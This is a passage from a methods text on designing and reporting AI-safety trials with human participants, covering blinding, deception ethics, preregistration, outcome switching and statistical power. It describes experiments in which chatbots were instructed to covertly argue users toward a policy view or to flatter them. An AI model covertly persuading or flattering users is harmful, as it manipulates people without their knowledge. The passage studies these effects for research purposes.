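Conversation may be different, because people respond differently depending on who they think they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the person's initial view. Participants who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many explained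 that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed.

In contrast, Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* that labelling policy messages as written by AI or by a human expert did not change how persuasive they were. The experiment had over 1,500 American participants, most of whom believed the labels. The two results are compatible if Tomaino's explanation is right, because nobody can argue back at a written message. The topics also differed, and people may defend a political view more firmly than a preference about exercise.

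### Designs that hide the treatment

The simplest way to blind participants is to give everyone a chatbot and vary one feature of it. To test whether flattery makes users dependent, for example, researchers can give both arms the same model under the same name and instruct it to flatter users in only one arm. Participants then have similar expectations, so the comparison isolates the effect of flattery. This design does not measure the effect of having a chatbot compared with having none.

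Some features are hard to hide. If both arms use the same model but only one arm has safety filters, a participant may learn from the first refusal which version they have. Researchers can still hide the assignment until the first sensitive question and record how many participants get a refusal.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In the first, a custom-built chatbot argued against the user's prior view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing its purpose. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

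Covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the arms were equal in size and the analysis used no covariates, the 95% interval around the covert effect would run from about −0.05 to 0.12, and even its upper end is only a third of the open effect. Adjusting for prior views would narrow the interval.

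Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. This is a strong objection to applying results from arranged debates directly to everyday use. But the tenfold gap reflects more than concealment. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, while the open one spent a whole conversation on it. People in an openly persuasive conversation can also guess what the researchers hope to find, and some may report a change of mind to please them. The study also tested only one policy and one way of arguing, so a chatbot that steered conversations towards politics might have more influence.

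A convincing sham chatbot is harder to make than a sugar pill that looks like a drug, because participants can tell within a few questions that the chatbot knows nothing useful. An older or weaker model is a more convincing comparison, but the trial then estimates only what the newer model adds over that one. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends giving the control arm a placeholder interface with the same layout but the AI features disabled. This keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of a better-designed screen for an effect of AI, but participants will still notice that the AI is missing.

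Disguising an AI can also remove part of what makes it effective. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI was reliably more persuasive than expert humans. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human reply speed and message length. The researchers used these limits to investigate why the AI was more persuasive, and concluded that it rapidly supplied more information. A team that slowed an AI down to pass it off as a person would therefore underestimate how persuasive it is in ordinary use.

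### When the writing gives the arm away

Assessors who see no names or labels may still recognize AI-written work by its polish, length, headings or stock phrases, so the work itself can unblind them. Hróbjartsson's team excluded trials with a similar problem, in which assessors were no longer blind because X-rays showed the ceramic material of the experimental treatment.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing metadata, shuffling the work from both arms and using graders who have no other part in the study. These steps prevent careless disclosure, but the style of the work may still reveal that AI was used. The paper also sets a minimum for agreement between graders, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70. High agreement is weak evidence that grades are unbiased, since two graders with the same prejudice against AI prose will agree with each other. In the 2012 study, blinded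 and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of patients, but the results were still biased.

Some outcomes have no prose style that could reveal to graders who used the AI, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a laboratory sample contains enough of a substance. For a written plan, graders can check for specific correct steps instead of giving an overall mark. Participants can also answer in short, fixed fields, which leaves less room for style but may omit some of the reasoning the study was meant to measure.

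Another option is to rewrite every answer in a common style before grading. If a language model does the rewriting, it may also correct mistakes, and it would have more to correct in the control arm, which would shrink the measured effect of AI. Someone would have to check a sample of the rewritten answers against the originals.

Automated graders need the same precautions as human graders. Even when nothing in the files reveals the assignments, a language model may give higher scores to fluent or lengthy answers, or to prose that resembles its own. Researchers can test for this by taking answers from the control arm, restyling them as typical chatbot prose without changing their content, and grading both versions. If restyling raises scores by 5 points out of 100 and the trial found an advantage of 8 points for the AI arm, style could account for most of the result. The same test works for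 human graders, provided no grader sees both versions of an answer.

### Asking people to guess the arm

To find out whether blinding worked, researchers can ask assessors or participants to guess which arm each case belongs to. The researchers need to analyze the guesses separately for each arm, because a high score in one arm can look like skill when it isn't. For example, a grader who attributes 80% of all essays to AI, whatever their source, is right about 80% of the time in the AI arm but only about 20% of the time in the control arm.

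A simple index subtracts the share of wrong guesses from the share of correct ones. It is 0% for random guessing and 100% if every guess is right.

| Grader | Correct in AI arm | Correct in control arm | Index in AI arm | Index in control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Calls most essays AI | 80% | 20% | 60% | −60% |
| Recognizes the source | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

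A grader who can tell which essays were written with AI may be going by their quality rather than their style. If AI improves the essays, a grader who guesses that the good ones were written with AI will often be right without recognizing any telltale phrases. Researchers can ask graders to explain their guesses, or check whether they still guess correctly among essays with the same score.

Researchers should ask graders to guess which work involved AI only after they have finished scoring, because asking earlier encourages them to look for signs of AI. In a trial of two similar chatbots, participants' guesses about which one they used are more informative early on, because by the end those who did well may assume they had the better version. Asking early may also make participants suspicious, but asking only a random subset early and everyone else at the end would limit this problem.

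Researchers often don't publish the results of such tests. A 2017 study by Bello, Moustgaard and Hróbjartsson, cited by Moustgaard and colleagues, found that 4 in 10 clinical trials had formally tested for unblinding without reporting it, and that 1 in 10 had lost blinding without reporting it. A table of the graders' guesses is therefore much stronger evidence of blinding than a statement that they were blind.

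### Is expectation a bias or part of the treatment?

Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that blinding assessors and analysts is only a partial remedy, because participants still respond to their beliefs about AI. For Paskov and colleagues, the central choice is whether to treat those responses as a distortion to minimize or as an integral part of realistic AI use.

The case for removing the effect of participants' expectations is that they depend on the user and the time of the trial rather than on the model. If a famous model and an obscure one give equally good advice, but people work harder with the famous one, a trial may rank the famous one as more capable. Results from different years also become hard to compare, because public confidence in AI changes.

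However, real users have expectations too. A novice who believes a chatbot can guide them through a dangerous project may attempt one they would otherwise have dismissed as impossible. This encouragement is part of the risk, and a trial that equalized expectations would not measure it.

The right choice depends on the safety claim.

| Safety claim | What to do about expectations | Suitable comparison |
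|---|---|---|
| A new model adds little to its predecessor | Equalize them | Both models under the same name |
| Access to a chatbot gives novices little help with dangerous work | Keep and record them | Access against no access |
| A covertly biased chatbot does not shift opinions | Keep users unaware of the bias | Biased against unbiased chatbot |
| Reviewers with an AI assistant catch more errors | Match those of reviewers at work | Assistant, with its normal workplace briefing, against no assistant |

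Even if a trial lets participants' expectations affect its results, it should not let every reaction to group assignment do so. Control participants may be disappointed at being randomly assigned to work without a chatbot, and try less hard. A real attacker without AI has not been through random assignment, so this disappointment is an artefact of the trial, even if the AI arm's enthusiasm is not. Offering the control arm chatbot access after the study, or an equally attractive reward, may reduce the disappointment.

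*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* recommends placebo controls, active controls or explicit measurement of expectations. Measurement takes the fewest resources and requires no deception. Asking all participants just after assignment how well they expect to do shows how much expectations differ between the arms. Because the answers come after assignment, they are unsuitable for covariate adjustment.

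Researchers can separate the effect of AI help from the effect of believing one has it by varying both the help and what participants are told. In an invented example, 20% of people succeed without AI when they know they have none, 24% succeed without it when they believe they have it, and 35% succeed with it when they know they have it. Belief then accounts for 4 of the 15 points gained. A fourth group that gets AI help without knowing it would show whether the help works equally well without the belief. This design needs more participants and a convincing sham.

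### The cost of deception

Researchers can blind participants without lying to them. Patients in a drug trial usually agree to take part knowing that they may get a placebo. Researchers comparing two chatbots can likewise tell participants at the start that there are two versions and that they will learn the difference at the end. Falsely telling people that they have AI support makes their consent less informed.

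Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, notes that experimental economists effectively ban deception, while psychologists permit it under ethical rules that include debriefing, in which researchers explain the truth afterwards. Collins finds that deception is common in research on how people interact with AI. In one study, researchers wrote the advice that participants received from a "simulated AI", making it right 75% of the time. In another, researchers told participants that a model was 85% accurate, although the predictions shown in part of the main task were only 58.3% accurate. Collins points out that people who relied too heavily on that model may simply have believed the researchers, so their reliance is poor evidence of an irrational bias.

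Deception also affects later studies. Many participants come from online platforms where they complete one experiment after another, and those who learn in a debriefing that an AI was fake may distrust the next one, so their expectations in that trial would depend partly on other researchers' deception. Collins adds that findings from a fake AI apply to real systems only if participants believed in it and behaved as they would with a real one, which researchers rarely check. Faking an AI is also harder to justify on practical grounds now that language models make it easy to provide a working one.

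Covert persuasion is harder to study ethically, because telling participants the chatbot's purpose in advance would mean the persuasion was no longer covert. Researchers can ask for consent to use a chatbot whose behaviour may vary in undisclosed ways, exclude topics likely to cause distress, and tell everyone afterwards which view the chatbot promoted. A sham assistant could be physically dangerous in a laboratory, because a novice might follow its made-up instructions with real chemicals.

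## What does registration prevent, and how does outcome switching get past it?

Even if blinded assessors score every answer fairly, researchers can mislead readers by choosing which scores to present as the main result. Registration guards against this by letting anyone compare the outcome the researchers promised with the one they published. The safeguard fails if nobody makes that comparison, which often happens in medicine.

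### How registration became compulsory in medicine

The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration before enrolment a condition of publication in its member journals. A 2007 US law required registration for most trials of drugs and medical devices, and the European Union has a similar law. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reports that registrations rose sharply as a result. These rules concern medical treatments, so a team testing whether a chatbot helps novices with biology usually registers voluntarily, on a general site such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted.

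To register a trial, researchers fill in a short form that states who can take part, what each arm receives, how many people they plan to enrol, when recruitment starts and how they will assign people to arms. They also list the primary and secondary outcomes and when they will measure each one. Registries that meet the World Health Organization's standards keep every earlier version, so researchers can't erase the original entry by editing it.

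### Ten outcomes, one false positive

Suppose a treatment does nothing and researchers test it on ten independent outcomes, each at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance that all ten find nothing is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 60%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 40%, and with 20 outcomes it is 64%.

Half of these false positives would make the treatment look harmful. A researcher who wants to show a benefit has a 22% chance of finding at least one false positive that favors the treatment among ten outcomes. Outcomes in a real trial tend to rise and fall together, which usually lowers all these figures. Researchers can keep the overall rate at 5% by naming one primary outcome in advance. They can also divide the threshold by the number of tests, here requiring p < 0.005 for each, but this makes real effects harder to detect.

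As with optional covariates, a developer that hopes to show its model is harmless can use several outcomes to hide a real effect. Suppose the model does help, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting this on each of ten independent outcomes. There is then an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) that at least one outcome shows no significant effect. If the developer can choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, it can pick that one and report "no significant uplift".

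Outcome switching means reporting a different primary outcome from the registered one without saying so. Medical researchers distinguish five kinds of change to a primary outcome, and Jones and colleagues counted each kind across 1,288 published trials. The examples below come from an invented AI trial that registered task completion at week eight as its primary outcome.

| Change | Example in an AI trial | Share of medical trials |
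|---|---|---|
| A new primary outcome appears | The paper leads with "correct steps", which the plan never mentioned | 13% |
| The registered primary outcome disappears | The paper never reports task completion | 9% |
| The registered primary outcome becomes secondary | Task completion appears in a later table | 7% |
| A secondary outcome becomes primary | The paper leads with user confidence, planned as a side measure | 5% |
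| The time of measurement changes | The paper reports completion at week four | 8% |

One trial can appear in several rows. The true shares may be higher because some of the underlying studies did not look for every kind of change.

Researchers can also keep an outcome's name and change its definition. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.94 and the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.89. If the registry and the paper both listed only "bleeding", a reader would not notice a change of definition. The results of an AI trial could vary just as much with the definition of "successful plan" or "harmful advice".

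### How often medical trials change their outcomes

Jones and colleagues reviewed 27 studies that had compared registry entries with published papers. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. The middle half of the studies found rates between 17% and 45%, and the full range was 0% to 100%, though the 100% came from a study of a single trial. The reviewers judged only five of the 27 studies to have a low risk of bias, and the studies' methods varied too much to calculate a pooled average.

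Among studies that used outcomes registered before the trial began, the median discrepancy rate was higher, at 41%. One likely reason is that researchers who register late can enter the outcome they already intend to publish. A low discrepancy rate can therefore mean that researchers kept to their plans or that they wrote the plans after the trial began.

Later estimates are similar or lower. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which 33.4% of 389 trials had changed a registered primary outcome, and a 2017 study that found switching in 18% of 216 cancer trials. Their search was not systematic, so these figures are examples rather than an updated average.

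Trials sometimes change for good reasons, and some discrepancies are clerical, so a discrepancy does not prove that anyone chose the outcome for its result. But innocent changes should not consistently favour significant findings. Prieto and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which 19 of the 23 changes whose effect the researchers could judge favoured significant findings, and another study in which 54 of 82 did. These proportions suggest that results influenced at least some of the choices, though researchers could not judge the effect of many other changes.

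Industry funding does not explain outcome switching. Nine studies in the 2015 review compared funding sources. Eight found no significant relationship, and one found fewer discrepancies in industry-funded trials.

### The COMPare letters

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether medical journals would correct the record when told of a discrepancy. They checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and sent the journal a letter about each trial with an undeclared discrepancy. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and explain any changes.

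| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters needed | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *British Medical Journal* published its letters only as online comments, though it also issued a formal correction to one trial. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter.

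The 87% is far higher than the 31% in the 2015 review because it also counts secondary and added outcomes. A trial could report its primary outcome correctly and still get a letter for adding another outcome without saying so. The trials added 365 such outcomes, an average of 5.4 each. Only 13 of the 67 trials (19%) left out a planned primary outcome. The *New England Journal of Medicine* had an excellent record on primary outcomes, so most of the letters it rejected must have concerned lesser discrepancies. But trials in that journal correctly reported only 47% of their planned secondary outcomes, which often include a treatment's side effects.

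Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report. Editors at *Annals* suggested that switching was acceptable if it did not affect the main results. Several editors seemed not to know that CONSORT lets authors change outcomes if they declare the change. A journal can therefore endorse a rule its own staff misunderstand, and an AI conference that adopted a registration policy would need someone to enforce it.

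### Fewer positive results after registration

Large heart trials provide evidence that registration changes results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

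Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. The share of trials with a placebo comparison hardly changed, from 60% to 64%, so the later drugs were not tested against much stronger alternatives. Industry took part in nearly all the later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely. Twelve of the later trials also found significant benefits on cardiovascular measures other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present these as their main results, between 48% and 56% of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

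But this is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't separate the effect of registration from other changes over the same period. The sample has no large unregistered trials from after 2000 to show what would have happened without registration. Approvals of new cardiovascular drugs had also been falling since about 1998, perhaps because researchers had already found the easiest treatments.

The later trials also measured different outcomes. Judging by the descriptions in Kaplan and Irvin's tables, ten of the 17 earlier successes involved intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery. Only four of the 25 later trials used such a measure as their primary outcome, and most of the rest counted deaths, heart attacks or strokes, which are harder to reduce. This change doesn't fully explain the lower success rate, because the rate also fell among trials that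 measured deaths and other clinical events, from about seven in 14 to one in 21.

The timing also makes it less certain that registration caused the fall. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Many of them must have registered their plans after they had begun, when registration could do less to bind them. Trialists may also have adopted better habits over the same period. For instance, all 25 later papers clearly identified a primary outcome, compared with 23 of the 30 earlier ones.

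The 8% is also rough, because it comes from only 25 trials and has a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 26%. In a broader set of 120 very large trials, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment. Registration probably contributed to the fall in the share of heart trials that found a benefit, but we can't tell from this comparison how much.

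### What psychologists did with their plans

Psychologists took up registration, which they usually call preregistration, after a series of failed replications. In 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began awarding a badge to papers with a public plan. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues compared the earliest of these papers with their plans in *Comparing dream to reality* (2021). They excluded 11 of the 38 plans, four because they could not tell which document was the final plan and seven because basic details were missing.

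Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The remaining 24 (89%) had at least one undisclosed deviation. The most common were in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12 studies). Changing the exclusions after seeing the data can turn a null result into a significant one, because a few unusual participants often determine whether a small study reaches significance.

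The 89% includes trivial cases. One of the disclosed deviations was a sample of 81 children instead of 80, and an undisclosed change of that size would have counted against a study. Claesen and colleagues also gave authors the benefit of the doubt when a plan was vague, so they may have missed other deviations.

In a larger audit of 459 preregistered studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, more than half had added or dropped hypotheses. *Psychological Science* has since abandoned its preregistration badge, which it had awarded regardless of how detailed the plan was. Authors must now state which parts of each study they preregistered and whether they deviated from the plan. The journal also scrutinizes unregistered studies for the same kinds of flexibility, because otherwise authors could avoid questions by not registering.

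In 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko et al., 2023), which had reported that new findings replicated well when researchers used large samples, preregistration and open methods. One reason for the retraction was that the team had not preregistered the analyses behind the paper's main claim, although the paper said it had. Critics found the discrepancy in the project's public records. The records had not prevented the false statement, but outsiders could not have disproved it without them.

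### Rubin's objection

The psychologist Mark Rubin doubts that knowing the original plan helps readers. *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (Rubin, 2020) distinguishes historical transparency, which lets readers compare what researchers did with what they had planned, from contemporary transparency, which lets readers compare it with everything the researchers could reasonably have done. Contemporary transparency comes from shared data and materials, a clear rationale, and checks that the result holds up under other analyses. Rubin argues that it makes historical transparency unnecessary. If researchers planned test A but used test B, he argues, readers should ask whether B is a good test, and they can answer that without knowing about A.

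Rubin applies this to multiple outcomes using a cartoon in which researchers test whether 20 colours of jelly bean cause acne and find a link only for green. If they claim that jelly beans of any colour cause acne, hiding the other 19 tests is misleading. But readers could discover those tests from the shared data without a registration.

Rubin is right that a registered plan can be a bad one. Choosing a weak measure early does not make it a better measure, and a result that holds under every sensible analysis deserves more trust than one that appears only under the registered analysis. Rubin's argument is less convincing about concealed tests, because researchers who want to hide the results for 19 colours can also leave them out of the shared data.

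In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) answers a similar argument, that machine learning researchers need only publish their code. Published code lets others repeat the final analysis, but it does not show the versions the researchers tried and abandoned. Busy reviewers must then search for alternatives that the original team already knows about.

Rubin's alternative depends on public data and materials, but a team studying a dangerous capability, such as AI help with biological weapons, may have good reason to publish neither. Readers then cannot run their own analyses, so a dated plan may be one of the few things they can check.

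### Three kinds of plan

People use "registered" for documents that offer very different amounts of protection.

| Document | What it fixes | Deadline | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | Design, sample size and outcomes | Before the first participant enrols | Often nobody outside the team |
| Statistical analysis plan | Exact tests, groups analysed and handling of missing data | Before anyone sees results by arm | Statisticians and, for drugs, regulators |
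| Registered report | The whole method and analysis | Before data collection | A journal's reviewers |

A registry entry is usually too brief to specify the full analysis. An outcome listed as "accuracy on biology questions" leaves open how to score half-right answers, whether to adjust for prior skill and how to handle participants who drop out. The analysis plan settles these questions, but it can come later than the registry entry, as it did in the Active Site trial.

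In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan before the study takes place and promises to publish the results whatever they are. This gives researchers less reason to switch outcomes, because a null result will still be published. It also lets reviewers fix a poor design before the study begins. Developers running safety studies have a further reason to use this format, because the promise to publish is hard to withdraw and an alarming result is therefore less likely to stay inside the company.

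### When researchers may change the plan

A sensible rule allows some changes to the registered plan. The data may violate an assumption of the planned statistical test, a supplier may discontinue the equipment, or the plan may contain a mistake. Simine Vazire, the editor of *Psychological Science*, points out that deviating can be much better than sticking to the plan.

Whether a change is legitimate depends mainly on what the researchers knew when they made it. Before they have any data, they can revise freely as long as they file the new version. Once data collection has started, they can still make changes for reasons unrelated to the difference between the arms, provided they haven't seen the results by arm. Active Site made this kind of change when it lowered its threshold for virus production. After researchers have seen the results by arm, they should report the planned analysis and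 present anything new as exploratory, meaning it suggests an idea for a later study to test.

Researchers can avoid many awkward changes to their plan by including conditional rules, which let the design adapt to the data without giving anyone a choice to abuse. Vaccaro gives the example of a pilot in which accuracy is below 20% or above 90%. The plan can state in advance what the researchers will do in each case, such as switching to a reserve set of harder questions if accuracy is too high.

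Researchers also need to disclose every change. The psychologists Emily Willroth and Olivia Atherton designed a table for this, and *Psychological Science* now encourages authors to use it. For each deviation, authors enter the original plan, what they did instead, when and why they changed it, and how the change affects the interpretation. But disclosing a change does not justify it. Goldacre and colleagues counted openly declared switches as correct reporting without judging the reasons for them, so a trial could pass their check with a badly chosen outcome.

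### A study of AI oversight with disclosed deviations

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked whether people can spot an AI system's errors when they know it is right most of the time. They registered plans for two experiments and listed their departures from those plans in an appendix.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four difficult questions each on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They discussed each question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered three of the four in each subject correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. The team registered eight predictions, and four failed. Most importantly, people working with the model were right 71% of the time, significantly worse than the model's 75%. Reading the arguments did not improve results overall.

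In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received AI-written suggestions for what to look up. The suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without (p = 0.19).

| Disclosed deviation | Assessment |
|---|---|
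| A corrected error in the statistical models of the first experiment | Harmless: the team reports that it did not meaningfully change any result |
| Wider recruitment for the first experiment | Mostly foreseen: the plan allowed it if too few people signed up |
| 67 people in the first wave of the second experiment and 39 in the second, instead of 70 and 36 | Minor: the total stayed at 106 |
| New instructions and a bonus for correct answers in the second wave | The most serious: it altered the conditions halfway through |
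| An extra group of ten people without AI | Harmless if readers treat it as exploratory, as the team asks |

The change between waves matters because the results differed. In the first wave, people with the suggestions did significantly worse than those without (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). In the second, they did slightly better (75% against 74%, p = 0.54). Assignment to groups was random within each wave, so both comparisons are fair. But a team that wanted a striking result could have published only the first wave and warned that AI help damages oversight. Recchia and colleagues kept the registered comparison of all 106 people as the main result and labelled the separate waves exploratory.

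The study's best-known finding was exploratory, not a result of its registered tests. After researching online, people in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, which is the confirmation bias in the paper's title. The finding that arguments for both sides helped when the model was wrong was also exploratory, and the closest registered prediction failed (p = 0.48). The body of the paper distinguishes exploratory results from registered ones, but the abstract presents both findings without saying they were exploratory. Both may well be true, and the first matters a great deal for any safety claim that relies on human reviewers. A new study should register them as its main predictions.

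### What an AI registration must add

"Access to a chatbot" describes a treatment less completely than a drug's name and dose do. Vaccaro proposes a registration template for experiments whose subjects are AI systems, and much of it also suits trials with people. Under the template, researchers record the exact model version, the date of access, the randomness settings, and the limits on length and repeated attempts. They also copy the prompts word for word, because small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour.

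For a trial with people, the plan should also list the model's safety filters, the tools it can use (such as web search or code execution), and the tools available to the control arm. It should state how the team will handle model updates. Such details are easily confused. The main text of Recchia and colleagues' paper names GPT-4 as the source of the arguments that participants read, but an appendix names ChatGPT 3.5.

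Vaccaro showed how much these choices can matter by testing anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

Critics, including the economist John Horton, argue that preregistering such experiments is pointless when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes registration more necessary, since researchers can quietly run hundreds of versions. Trials with people are too expensive to repeat this way, but if a language model grades the participants' work, researchers can cheaply regrade everything with a new prompt in minutes and keep the grades they prefer. The plan should therefore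 specify the grading model, its prompt, and what happens when the model refuses to grade an answer or its grades differ from another grader's.

Vaccaro also asks for the pilot history, including how many prompts and models the team tried before settling on its plan. Trying 15 prompts is legitimate preparation, but if the team kept the one that produced the expected result, the registered test partly repeats a result it had already seen.

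### Sealing a hazardous plan

A public plan can be dangerous. The registration for a trial on biological weapons might list the steps an attacker needs and the mistakes that graders look for. Researchers can instead keep the plan secret and post its hash on a public registry, which records the date. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. After the trial, an auditor with permission to read the plan runs the file through the same function and checks that the strings match.

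This method has two fixable weaknesses. If the plan is short and predictable, an outsider could guess its wording and test each guess against the string, so the team should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. A dishonest team could also hash five plans, each with a different primary outcome, and later reveal only the one that suits its results. To prevent this, the public entry should identify the trial, declare that the string covers its only plan, and name the auditor, who receives the file before data collection begins.

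A team can safely publish most of its plan, including the sample size, the method of assignment, the statistical test and a general description of the primary outcome, such as "completes all three laboratory tasks". It needs to seal only the details of the tasks. Outsiders can then check the main comparison and need to trust the auditor only about the sealed details.

### Automated comparison with RegCheck

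Comparing a paper with its plan is slow, and took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. In an older survey of medical reviewers, only 34.3% had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that uses language models to speed up the comparison.

The user supplies the registration and the paper and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. The software splits both documents into short passages and finds the ones most relevant to each item. A language model compares these passages and returns one of three verdicts: deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. Each verdict comes with word-for-word quotations, so the user can check it against the originals. By default the software judges each item separately, because a mistake about one could otherwise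 influence the next.

Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary diabetes trial. RegCheck compares 11 items and finds five matches, three deviations and three cases with too little evidence. The first deviation is a switched primary outcome: the registry entry listed the average change in blood sugar, but the paper reports the share of patients who got below a threshold. The second is a change in the kidney-function limit for excluding patients, from 30 to 45, which a tired reviewer could easily miss. The third is a sample of 212 instead of 300, which the paper discloses and attributes to slow recruitment. RegCheck flags all three, and the user decides which ones matter.

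An invented example shows how the tool works but not how accurate it is, which Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating. Reviewers need permission to upload a confidential manuscript, although they can run the software on their own computer. An auditor with a sealed plan would have to run it that way.

RegCheck also depends on the quality of the plan. If researchers register only "performance with AI" as their outcome, almost any outcome they report will match. If a team tries 15 prompts, registers the one that worked and never mentions the others, its paper will match its plan on every item.

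## Why do small samples mislead in both directions?

A paper can fully match its registered plan and still report a study too small to answer its question. Small studies often miss real effects and tend to overestimate the ones they find. In AI safety, these errors can lead people to overlook a risk or to think it is larger than it is.

### Power in the Active Site trial

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. It rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect, and falls when researchers demand stronger evidence before calling a result significant. Researchers usually aim for power of 80% or 90%.

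To choose a sample size, researchers have to guess the results. Before the Active Site trial began, Hong and colleagues assumed the success rates below.

| Task | Assumed, without AI | Assumed, with AI | Actual, without AI | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
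| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, a common approximation gives the sample size:

people per arm = (1.64 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.64 comes from a one-sided test at the 5% level and the 1.28 from 90% power. With 18.8% and 40.4%, the formula gives 72 people per arm, and a slightly more exact version gives the team's figure of about 75.

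The guess for cell culture without AI was good, but cloning and virus production proved far harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds (a rise to 12.3%) and 73% power to detect a tripling. Even these figures look too high, because Fisher's exact test, which the trial used, is conservative when successes are rare. A direct calculation with that test gives only about 23% power for a doubling.

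Detecting a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, with 90% power would take about 350 people per arm. At the trial's cost per participant, that comes to nearly $9 million, though some costs would not grow with the sample.

The small number of successes also explains why the interval around the risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) is so wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The lower end would mean that access to the models cut novices' success rate by about three-quarters, and the upper end would mean that access more than doubled it.

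### Why significant results exaggerate

With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed at least 13 successes among its 77 people to reach significance, a rate of 17%, or 2.6 times the control rate. If the models had in fact doubled the odds of success, the true ratio of success rates would have been about 1.9, so any significant result with that control arm would have overstated the effect.

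The same thing happens in any study with low power. Chance pushes some estimates above the true effect and others below it, and only the high ones reach statistical significance. The table shows the average exaggeration among significant results from a one-sided test at the 5% level, assuming estimates follow a bell curve around the true effect.

| Power | Average significant estimate, relative to the true effect |
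|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7 times |
| 36% | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 1.1 times |

Small studies can exaggerate an effect even when no one cheats. If ten teams run small studies of a modest effect and the two with significant results get all the attention, readers will think the effect is nearly three times its real size. They will then take a larger study as evidence that the danger has shrunk or that the first teams were careless.

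### When "no effect" is good news

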